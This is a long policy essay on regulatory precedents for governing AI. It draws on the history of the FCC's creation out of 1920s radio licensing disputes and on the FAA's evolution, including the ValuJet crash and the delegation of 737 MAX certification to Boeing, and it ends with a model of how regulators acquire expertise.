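Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 by combining the powers of a radio commission with another commission's powers over telephones and telegraphs. Some people who want a single AI agency cite it as a precedent. Topper, in *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, urges Congress to "think big, as it did in 1927 and 1934". But Congress was solving a different problem in each of those years, and the four questions about the AEC help to distinguish them. In 1927 it replaced a law that had given one department too little power over radio, and in 1934 it brought the divided powers over radio and wires under one agency.

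### Radio and telephones before 1927

From 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress had set up to regulate railways, also had power over interstate telephone and telegraph rates. Railways took up most of its time, and it seldom used this power.

Radio came under a different law, the Radio Act of 1912, which required anyone who transmitted across state lines to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress was thinking mainly of ships and of companies that sent telegrams by radio, since regular public broadcasting did not begin until 1920.

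One station could come under both laws. The district court's opinion in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) reprints a Commerce Department licence that also made the station subject to the ICC's statute, as far as that statute applied.

By the end of 1922 there were 576 broadcasting stations, and the Department of Commerce had directed most of them to the same wavelength. Early in 1923 its secretary, Herbert Hoover, called the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* and wrote that his department had no adequate solution until Congress released wavelengths it had reserved for the government.

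### Two court cases and an open dial

Hoover had tried to limit interference by refusing some licences. The Intercity Radio Company had sent telegrams by radio between New York and other cities since 1920. When its licence expired in November 1921, Hoover declined to renew it because he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations.

The company sued and won. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia held that the Secretary had to license every applicant who met the conditions in the act. His only discretion was in choosing the wavelength that would cause the least interference. The court quoted the House committee that had recommended the bill, which wanted licences to provide "an enumeration" of the country's stations, much like the official register of merchant ships.

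Hoover nevertheless kept reasonable order for three more years. According to Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, the Commerce Department opened about 70 channels in 1923 and gave the clearest ones to the larger broadcasters. When the channels filled up, it made some stations share hours and stopped processing new applications, in defiance of the Intercity ruling. It also let anyone who bought a station take over its licence. Hoover wanted a new law, but he recalled that members of Congress kept telling him, "it is working well, so why bother?"

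Then Zenith, a radio manufacturer, challenged the arrangement. Its licence let it broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other hours on a wavelength outside its licence, and the government prosecuted the company.

The district judge found for Zenith in April 1926, reasoning that Congress had written its own regulations into the 1912 act and had withheld from the Secretary "the power to prescribe additional regulations". He also could find no standard that Congress had given the Secretary for dividing hours between Zenith and General Electric, and he doubted that Congress could constitutionally hand over such a choice without one.

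The two rulings conflicted over how much the Secretary could control, so Hoover asked the Justice Department for its opinion. On July 8, 1926, the acting attorney general, William Donovan, replied that the Secretary could not assign wavelengths, set hours or limit a station's power, but still had to license everyone who qualified.

Stations could now choose their own frequencies. Hazlett quotes a magazine report from December 1926 that some 75 new stations had started since July and about as many had changed wavelength. Listeners heard their favourite programmes through "squeals, whistles, or jumbled words" from another station. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, calls the result "chaos on the airwaves".

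Congress responded in December 1926 with a resolution that limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days and required applicants to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of February 23, 1927 then created the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse licences and assign wavelengths, transmitting power and operating hours. The commission's standard was whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

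The House wanted the Secretary of Commerce to have these powers, while the Senate wanted a separate commission. Under their compromise, the commission would do most of the licensing for a year and then hand the work to Commerce. Congress kept extending that period, and in 1929 it let the commission continue indefinitely. Congress faces much the same choice today between Sunstein's AI commission and the bills that would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department.

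### Whether interference required a regulator

In the standard account, the chaos of 1926 showed that radio needed a regulator. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a 1943 Supreme Court opinion that nature limits how many stations can operate without interfering with one another. He thought regulation was as vital to radio as traffic control was to the car.

The economist Ronald Coase rejected this reasoning in a 1959 article, "The Federal Communications Commission". Almost everything people use is scarce, including land, and nobody can grow wheat on a field while others park cars on it. The usual solution is to give someone the exclusive right to use the field and let that person sell it. Coase argued that the same would work for frequencies:

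1. Stations interfere with one another when nobody has an enforceable right to a frequency.
2. The law can define such a right, for instance to broadcast on one frequency, in one area, at a certain power.
3. Once the right exists, its owner can sue an intruder, or accept some interference in return for payment.
4. The government therefore has no need to judge which applicant deserves the frequency, and can sell it to the highest bidder.

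Essential Scholars (2023) explains that Coase thought policy should aim to get the most value out of the radio spectrum, the range of usable frequencies, and not simply minimise interference. Experts mocked the idea of auctions, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011). The FCC held its first auction in July 1994, and by the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

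Coase thought that Congress had made an honest mistake because it never seriously considered property rights. Hazlett agrees with his economics but disputes his history. People in the 1920s understood property in frequencies very well, because they were buying and selling it. In 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF for $1 million. The buyer attributed only $200,000 of that to the equipment and the rest to the channel.

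A state court was also beginning to protect such rights. In September 1926 a rival station in Chicago moved close to the frequency of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, and the newspaper sued. The rival replied that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and blamed listeners' poor receivers. In November, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson held that WGN had acquired a right by using the frequency first and investing in its audience. He ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away until a final hearing. The Federal Radio Commission later chose the same separation for stations in the same city.

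Hazlett argues that Congress stepped in before the courts could finish resolving the problem because licensing gave politicians some influence over a powerful new medium and protected large, established broadcasters from competitors. The evidence about the broadcasters is strong. In 1925, before the chaos, an industry conference asked for a halt to new licences and opposed widening the broadcast band. In April 1927 the new commission decided against widening the band, though doing so was an obvious way to reduce crowding. It also let the major stations keep their places.

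Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew about property rights but argue that it made its choice because lawmakers feared a few companies would buy up the stations and control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". If one company bought every newspaper, someone could start another, but the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations. Moss and Fein also point out that Congress banned foreigners from holding licences, which station owners had little reason to want because it reduced the number of possible buyers.

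Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, which has the same main title as the 1990 article, replies that Congress re-enacted the whole Radio Act in 1934 after seeing seven years of results, so it presumably approved of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Congress only to transfer existing powers that year and to consider further changes later.

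The two explanations are compatible, since a lawmaker could fear monopoly and still write a law that suited the largest stations. Coase and Hazlett are persuasive that preventing interference did not require officials to judge who served the public interest. They are less persuasive that courts could have managed without a regulator. *Oak Leaves* was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge about two stations in the same city. Radio waves cross state lines, and courts in different states could have taken years to agree on the rights of hundreds of stations. Even the auctions that Coase inspired depend on the FCC to define what it is selling.

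### What Congress merged in 1934

By 1934 the Radio Commission licensed stations, while the ICC still had power over telephone and telegraph rates. That February, Roosevelt told Congress in *A Recommendation for the Creation of the Federal Communications Commission* (1934) that the ICC was responsible for transport and the Federal Power Commission for power, but communications had "no single Government agency charged with broad authority". He asked Congress to transfer the Radio Commission's powers and the ICC's powers over communications to a new body. He also wanted the new body to investigate the companies and recommend further laws at the next session.

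Roosevelt's message gave "clarity and effectiveness" as the reasons for a merger and mentioned no accident or breakdown caused by the division. Congress passed the Communications Act within four months.

The FCC was not fully unified at first. The bill in the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934) would have required separate divisions for radio, telephones and telegraphs, with the full commission settling disputes over which division should handle a matter. The final act made divisions optional, but the FCC set up three and kept them until 1937.

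Telephones got more attention after the merger. In 1935 Congress gave the FCC money to investigate the telephone industry, and FCC staff spent several years examining AT&T's costs and its control of equipment supply. The ICC had done nothing comparable in more than 20 years. This is perhaps the best evidence for the merger, although Congress could have ordered and paid for such an investigation at the ICC.

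Roosevelt was soon "thoroughly dissatisfied" with the FCC's legal framework and administrative machinery, as he wrote in *Letter Recommending Reorganization of the Federal Communications Commission* (1939). He wanted Congress to set policies clear enough that the agency would have no difficulty interpreting them. The merger had put the powers in one agency without settling what the agency should use them for.

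### Where telephones ended and computers began

Congress had defined the FCC's field by technology, as communication by wire or radio. This definition became hard to apply in the 1960s because computers were starting to route messages and customers were using telephone lines to reach distant computers.

The company Bunker-Ramo, for example, sent share prices to stockbrokers over leased lines. It planned to let brokers use the same system to send messages to one another, but AT&T and the telegraph company Western Union refused to lease it lines for this. They thought only regulated carriers like themselves should pass messages between customers. It was unclear whether the new service would make Bunker-Ramo a telegraph company, which the FCC would have to regulate, or whether it would still be a computer company.

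The FCC took up such questions in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries, the first of which began in 1966. In 1971 the FCC decided to regulate message switching but not data processing. If a service did both, its treatment would depend on which was the main part. Large telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, staff and equipment, so that they could not charge its costs to telephone customers. In 1973 an appeals court upheld most of these rules but struck down some that it thought regulated the data-processing business itself, over which the FCC had no authority.

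The test soon led to a dispute. In 1975 AT&T wanted to offer a terminal that could store and correct text before sending it. IBM objected that this was data processing, which a 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from selling. The FCC's staff agreed with IBM, but the commissioners overruled them.

In 1980, at the end of the second inquiry, the FCC replaced the test with a distinction between two kinds of service:

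| | Basic service | Enhanced service |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Moves a customer's information without changing it | Uses a computer to change or add to the information, or lets the customer use stored data |
| Example | An ordinary telephone call | A voicemail box |
| Regulation | Rates and duties of a telephone carrier | None of these |

Telephone companies that sold enhanced services had to let competitors use the underlying lines on the same terms. Early internet providers benefited because they could reach customers over telephone lines without becoming regulated carriers. In the third inquiry, from 1985, the FCC tried to replace the requirement for separate companies with rules on accounting and access, but an appeals court twice rejected parts of this plan.

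In 1996 Congress adopted much the same distinction, between telecommunications services and information services. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, classified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, reversed that in 2017 and restored it in 2024. The limits of the FCC's authority were still in dispute nearly 60 years after the first inquiry. In January 2025 an appeals court, no longer deferring to the agency after *Loper Bright*, ruled that broadband is an information service.

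A regulator for "AI" would probably have this problem sooner, and the computing thresholds that define frontier models would need revising too.

The Computer Inquiries are also somewhat encouraging. The FCC regulated the companies that owned the telephone lines and left alone most of what people did with those lines, although it could have claimed authority over every computer connected to a telephone. This resembles a split between a regulator of models and regulators of their uses. However, the FCC was mostly worried that telephone monopolies would overcharge customers or shut out rivals, whereas an AI regulator would also have to judge whether the model itself was dangerous.

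### What the case supports, and where the parallel fails

The chaos of 1926 is good evidence that a jurisdictional gap can do harm, but it does little to show that dividing powers among agencies is a mistake. The Commerce Department was the only department that licensed private stations, and the court rulings would have left it just as powerless if it had also regulated telephone rates. Congress could have closed the gap by giving Hoover the missing powers, as the House wanted. Similarly, Congress could give an agency the power to stop the release of a dangerous AI model without merging any of the agencies that oversee its uses.

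Hoover's experience also shows the risk of relying on cooperation. His system worked while broadcasters accepted it, and its success gave Congress a reason to do nothing. The system collapsed within three months of the Zenith ruling. The Trump administration's accord with AI companies has no statute behind it either, so it could fail quickly if a large developer ignored it.

The 1934 merger gives only modest support for combining agencies. It probably made sense because some companies worked in both fields and the ICC had neglected telephones. But it did not end disputes with other agencies. In 2021 the FCC auctioned frequencies for 5G mobile phones for about $81 billion. The FAA, which had authority over aircraft, then warned that the signals might disturb instruments that measure an aircraft's height, and in January 2022 AT&T and Verizon had to delay switching on transmitters near some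 airports.

Radio is also a poor parallel for AI because the number of AI models has no natural limit like the one Frankfurter used to justify licensing. Two strong stations in the same city cannot use the same frequency without interfering with each other, whereas any number of developers can train models on the same book. This difference weakens the analogy behind Topper's proposal that Congress treat public-domain knowledge as a public asset, as it did the airwaves, and make an AI commission its trustee.

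Coase's alternative doesn't work well for the worst AI risks either. WGN knew which station was interfering with its broadcasts and could sue or bargain with it. The future victims of an engineered epidemic cannot bargain with a developer in advance, and the developer could not afford to compensate them all afterwards.

The most important difference from AI is that radio interference is one physical problem. Engineers can measure it, and a regulator can reduce it by changing a station's frequency, power, location or hours. A gap of 50 kilocycles between stations' frequencies protected a church service and a dance band equally well. AI can give a patient bad medical advice, reject a loan applicant unfairly or help someone attack a power grid, and no single technical rule would prevent all three.

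## The Federal Aviation Administration: from a Commerce Department branch to a separate agency

In May 1926, a month after the Zenith ruling weakened Herbert Hoover's control of radio, President Coolidge signed a law that put Hoover's Commerce Department in charge of civil aviation. Apart from a wartime scheme that ended in 1919, no federal agency had licensed civilian pilots before. The Post Office had built radio stations and light beacons for its airmail routes, but most pilots navigated by roads and railways, and fatal accidents were routine, according to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*. Industry leaders asked for the law because they believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

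Congress and several presidents have since moved the work around repeatedly:

| From | Safety rules | Traffic control between airports | Accident investigation | Fares and routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Commerce Department | Airlines from 1935, Commerce from 1936 | Commerce Department | No general regulator |
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority | The Authority's administrator | Air Safety Board, inside the Authority | Civil Aeronautics Authority |
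| 1940 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Administration, in Commerce | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1958 | Federal Aviation Agency | Federal Aviation Agency | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1967 | Federal Aviation Administration, in Transportation | Federal Aviation Administration | National Transportation Safety Board | Civil Aeronautics Board, until deregulation |

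### A branch of the Commerce Department

The Air Commerce Act let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules, run navigation aids and investigate accidents. It also required the Secretary to foster air commerce, so the department had to both regulate and promote its industry 28 years before the AEC did.

Hoover set up a small Aeronautics Branch and borrowed the rest. As the FAA (2012) describes, three of its five units belonged to other bureaus: the lighthouse service looked after the airways, the Bureau of Standards did research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey made maps. This was a quick way to start, and the first regulations took effect seven months after the act. (The July FRONTIER Act would allow an AI under secretary about six.)

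The speed created a legal problem. The act gave the Secretary the power to make rules, but other officials issued most of them, so a court might have refused to enforce those rules. According to the FAA's chronology of its own history, the staff knew about the problem but were too busy with routine work to fix it. A proper code did not take effect until November 1937. An AI office inside Commerce could have the same problem if Congress gave a power to the Secretary but the office's staff used it.

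The branch also divided its attention between promoting aviation and keeping it safe. In September 1933 it cut the staff of its inspection and licensing service by 15 percent to help save $500,000, and told most applicants to travel to the inspectors. Two months later its new director, Eugene Vidal, announced a plan for an aeroplane that ordinary people could buy for about $700. The Public Works Administration set aside $500,000 for it, the same amount the branch was trying to save. Manufacturers called the plan unrealistic, and the money never came.

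The department had no money for air traffic control, so it turned to the airlines. They opened the first control centre at Newark in December 1935, after Vidal promised that the government would take over within 120 days, though it took seven months. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, except that the AI companies have no agreed date for handing anything over.

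### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

On May 6, 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in fog near Atlanta, Missouri, while its pilot was looking for somewhere to land. The crash killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, and seriously injured eight, according to the official report (reproduced in Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, 2025).

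The Commerce Department branch, by then called the Bureau of Air Commerce, investigated. It blamed a bad forecast from the Weather Bureau and misjudgements by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. But it also ran the radio beacons the pilot depended on, so it was partly investigating its own work.

A Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York held its own inquiry, and Time's *Transport Safety Search* reported the testimony in 1936. TWA's president said that the Kansas City radio beam was off while the plane was overhead in the fog. A Senate investigator said that the bureau blamed more than 80 percent of crashes on the weather or the pilots. A former official said he had inspected the airways, found them in a deplorable state, and lost his job after telling the committee. An assistant director of the bureau called part of his testimony a lie.

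The committee's report blamed faulty navigation aids, while the bureau blamed TWA. The airline and the bureau each had an obvious reason to blame the other, so it is hard to say now which explanation was right. Critics in Congress complained that the bureau was too close to the airlines to be objective, but in this case it had blamed the airline. Its responsibility for the beacons seems the more serious conflict of interest.

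An AI regulator would have the same conflict if a model it had approved did serious damage, because it would have to ask whether its own tests had been good enough.

### Independence in 1938, and half of it back in 1940

Members of Congress introduced more than 30 bills on aviation regulation between 1934 and 1938. President Roosevelt at first wanted the railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to regulate aviation too, so that one agency would handle all transport. By early 1938 he supported a separate body.

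The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved aviation from the Commerce Department to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, which had three parts. Five members made safety rules and controlled fares and routes, an administrator ran the airways and encouraged aviation, and a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. The president could dismiss the administrator at will but the other eight officials only for cause. Congress probably could not repeat that arrangement after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

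The arrangement lasted less than two years. In 1940 Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board and gave its work to the members who made the rules, now called the Civil Aeronautics Board. The people who wrote safety rules once again judged whether bad rules had contributed to a crash. The administrator went back to the Commerce Department, with responsibility for certificates, enforcement and traffic control. Congress could block the plan only if both chambers rejected it. The House voted against it, but the Senate approved it by 46 to 34.

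### The Grand Canyon and the 1958 act

By the mid-1950s the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules, the Civil Aeronautics Administration enforced them and directed civil traffic, and the armed forces ran their own systems. A committee was supposed to coordinate them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* quotes one participant, General Elwood Quesada, calling it "the most unsuccessful, abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest".

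The division affected both navigation and air traffic control. Civil and military engineers had developed separate navigation systems, and it took until August 1956 to agree on combining them. In December 1957 the Administration designated the airspace above 24,000 feet as a controlled area, but it could not require every aircraft there to follow controllers' instructions unless the Board changed its rules. In good weather, a military pilot could still cross an airliner's route without telling anyone.

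On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual rules, so they were responsible for spotting other planes. The FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, so the danger was well known.

The Grand Canyon collision is better evidence of neglect than of divided powers, because both planes were civilian and the main problem was a shortage of radar and controllers. Congress first responded by increasing funds for airway facilities from $16 million in the 1956 fiscal year to $75 million in 1957. Two collisions in 1958 are stronger evidence for combining powers. In April, an Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and in May, a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12.

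Lawmakers introduced bills for a single agency the day after the Maryland collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later. They could move quickly because the design already existed. Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to study the airways in February 1956, before the Grand Canyon collision. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent agency for the common needs of civil and military aviation, and by that November the airlines' trade association also supported one. Eisenhower had planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959, so the 1958 collisions brought the reform forward by months.

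The history therefore only partly supports the claim that Congress will regulate AI after a disaster. Disasters persuaded Congress to pass aviation laws, but someone had to have worked out beforehand what those laws should say. The competing AI bills of 2026 may be useful in the same way, even if none of them passes soon.

According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, the new Federal Aviation Agency took over safety rulemaking from the Board and became responsible for a common system of civil and military air navigation. It could turn the findings of an investigation into rules without waiting for another agency. After two airliners collided over New York in December 1960, it quickly limited speeds near airports and required pilots to report broken navigation equipment.

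A single agency can still overlook the danger of collisions between civil and military aircraft. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board soon found that data available to the FAA showed more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport since late 2021.

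### Why investigators left the regulator

Congress put the agency into the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and renamed it the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress also gave accident investigation to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was formally independent but still part of the department. In 1974 it took the NTSB out of the department. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could investigate accidents properly "unless it is totally separate and independent". The department ran much of the transport system and regulated the rest, so an honest investigation would sometimes have to criticise the department.

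The NTSB cannot make rules or punish anyone. It finds the probable cause of accidents and issues recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may decline. The NTSB reports that 82 percent of its more than 12,700 closed recommendations led to the recommended action. That figure covers every kind of transport and counts a minor change to a manual the same as a major redesign, so it may overstate the NTSB's influence, but that influence has clearly been large.

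AI has no equivalent. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI gave it access, and California's attorney general has had trouble getting records even with a subpoena. Most of the debate over AI regulators concerns who should approve or block models. Creating an investigator with a legal right to evidence would be a smaller reform than that, and Congress could do it under any of the three positions.

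### The board that protected airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept control of fares and routes after 1958. Its record is much worse than the safety agency's, although both oversaw the same companies.

To fly between states, an airline needed a certificate that its service met the "public convenience and necessity". Existing airlines could object that a route already had enough flights. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none. The airlines had wanted this kind of regulation, and the FAA's chronology credits their lobbyist with an important part in passing the 1938 act.

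The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over flights within a single state, so passengers could see what its regulation cost them by comparing fares on those flights with fares between states. In the mid-1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while one from Boston to Washington, about 60 miles longer, cost $41.67. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board closed at the start of 1985. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall.

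The two kinds of licence should therefore be judged separately. Regulators grant a safety certificate if an aircraft is fit to fly, regardless of competitors' aircraft. The Board based its certificates on whether the country needed another airline, which gave existing airlines a chance to argue that it did not. A law that licensed AI models could still burden small developers with the cost of testing, but it would be much less likely to repeat the Board's history if the regulator had no power to consider whether the market needed another model.

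### ValuJet 592

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. The plane was carrying 144 chemical oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks, according to AviationPros' *ValuJet Crash Spur Safety Changes*. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and packed them without the required safety caps. At least one went off in the hold and started a fire.

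The hold was class D, a type with neither smoke detectors nor extinguishers. Its designers relied on a tight seal, expecting any fire to use up the air and go out. The design failed because oxygen generators supplied the fire with oxygen.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact With Terrain* gives three probable causes. SabreTech failed to prepare and label the generators, ValuJet failed to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D holds. The NTSB had recommended such equipment in 1988, as Lopez reported for Flightglobal. The NTSB also found that the FAA had not monitored ValuJet's maintenance adequately or responded properly to earlier fires involving generators.

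ValuJet was a fast-growing discount airline. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested considering whether to make it requalify for its certificate, but it kept flying. Federico Peña, the transportation secretary, publicly called the airline safe after the crash. Five weeks later, ValuJet stopped flying under an agreement with the FAA, and Peña asked Congress to make safety the agency's only mission.

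That October the U.S. Congress passed a law with a section called "Elimination of dual mandate". The FAA would no longer regulate to promote the "development" of air commerce, and safety became its highest priority. But the law still told the agency to encourage civil aeronautics, and the lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they did not intend to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict.

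Congress also did not change the mandate of the FAA's space office, which licenses rocket launches and must still promote the industry. Anderson-Samways and colleagues single out that office as especially relevant to AI and give it an overall score in the 98th percentile, slightly higher than the FAA's.

It is unclear how much the old duty contributed to the ValuJet crash. The investigators did not list it as a cause, and an agency responsible only for safety might also have hesitated to require expensive equipment on thousands of aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of the 1996 reform, because Boeing designed it and the FAA certified it under the new wording.

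### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

The FAA and its predecessors have always relied on outsiders. In 1927 the Aeronautics Branch let 57 private doctors examine pilots, and from 1940 private examiners could give flying tests. Later the agency let manufacturers' engineers check designs on its behalf. It chose these engineers itself, and they answered to its staff on certification matters.

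Under a 2005 rule called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA began to delegate to whole companies. Boeing's arrangement started in 2009, and the company now chose the employees who would act for the FAA. They reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the MAX, about 45 people in an FAA office oversaw a Boeing organisation of roughly 1,500.

The FAA gave Boeing more of the certification work over time. A manufacturer divides certification into plans, each showing how one part of the aircraft will meet the rules. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

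The case for delegation is serious. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. American airlines also had a very good safety record in the decade before the MAX crashes, while this system was in use.

### The 737 MAX crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilot acting. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

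This happened to Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators, and did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report (2020) traces how the FAA missed the danger. Boeing first described MCAS as acting only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far and act at low speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the system, because it had promised Southwest Airlines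 a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Boeing also knew of a test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

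Delegation does not explain everything. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. FAA managers had also overruled agency specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance and crew errors. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. That finding is not very reassuring, since the FAA had approved MCAS under those procedures.

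The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer of large airliners picks to represent it.
- Managers at the manufacturer may not interfere with these employees' work, and may face penalties if they do.
- The manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.
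- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work that depends on them, and must keep certain new and critical features for its own staff to review.

### Private auditors for AI models

The independent verification organizations in several AI bills would be outside firms, so they would avoid the most obvious conflict in Boeing's arrangement. But the developer would still hire its auditor, and a strict auditor might lose the next contract. The government could also end up like the FAA office in Seattle, with a few dozen officials supervising many more private experts.

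The MAX case suggests that the duty to report bad news matters at least as much as who employs the auditor. The four Boeing employees had the test result the FAA needed but did not pass it on. An AI law could require auditors to send alarming findings straight to the regulator. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful after its initial review, so the law could require a new review when a developer makes a model more capable after the audit.

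The rule about new features would be harder to copy. Most of an airliner resembles earlier airliners, so the FAA can delegate review of the familiar parts and concentrate on the new ones. Nearly everything that matters in a frontier model may be new, so an AI regulator could delegate very little.

### What a crash tells investigators

An air crash is easy to recognise and count. Investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, and compare the number of crashes with the number of flights. In the 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board twice adopted a rule requiring recorders and twice withdrew it, first because of wartime shortages and then because there was no reliable device. The requirement lasted only after a third rule in 1957.

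The records that AI agents leave behind could serve as flight recorders for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. They would be much less useful for a model that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice, because the harm might never appear as a single event and nobody would know how many conversations to compare it with.

Aviation regulators also deal with essentially one kind of product, an aircraft that must carry people safely. The FAA certifies a particular design, which airlines may fly for decades. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and customers may use the same model to write software and to assess loans. It could write excellent software but assess loans unfairly, so a certificate that it was safe in general would mean very little.

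## Where regulators' expertise comes from

The FAA let Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft partly because it could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would compete for people whose skills are even scarcer.

James Landis's "The Administrative Process" (1938) is the classic defence of specialised agencies. Landis, who had served on the Federal Trade Commission and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that judges and legislators deal with too many subjects to regulate an industry well. He thought expertise comes from working on one problem full-time for years, so he preferred many agencies with narrow fields to a few with broad ones.

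Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Bank examiners have spent their careers on banks, but probably few have spent even a year studying how general-purpose models behave. Landis also largely assumed that able people would join the agencies and stay. But in a 1960 report for President-elect Kennedy, he complained of long delays and a decline in the quality of officials.

### Why an official would bother to learn

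Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, use a mathematical model to explain when officials become experts. It works as follows:

1. Congress sets limits within which an official may choose a policy. The outcome depends on the policy and on circumstances that nobody knows without studying them.
2. The official can study them, at some personal cost. The resulting knowledge is worth more inside the agency than in another job.
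3. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy outcomes. Others, the "slackers", care only about their pay. Congress can't tell which is which.
4. The official then leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay, but may lose the post anyway.
5. Congress decides how much freedom to give an official who has stayed, knowing whether that person is an expert.

In simplified notation, a zealot will study if

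*G*₁ + *ρ*(*G*₂ − *L*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of studying and *G*₁ is the official's gain from making better-informed decisions now. *G*₂ is the later gain from deciding as an expert instead of leaving the decision to a newcomer, *L* is the pay the official gives up by staying, and *ρ* is the chance of keeping the job. The model assumes that *G*₁ alone is too small to justify the cost.

In an example with invented numbers, *c* = 5, *G*₁ = 3, *G*₂ = 8 and *L* = 3. An official with a 90 percent chance of keeping the job studies, because the left side is 7.5, which is more than *c*, but at 30 percent it falls to 4.5 and the official doesn't. Even an official with a secure job gains nothing from knowing more without the freedom to make decisions. Slackers never study because they don't care about the outcome. If Congress outbid private employers, it would keep the slackers too, and they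 still wouldn't learn.

Congress must therefore choose between having experts with strong views, who will push policy somewhat towards those views, and having no experts.

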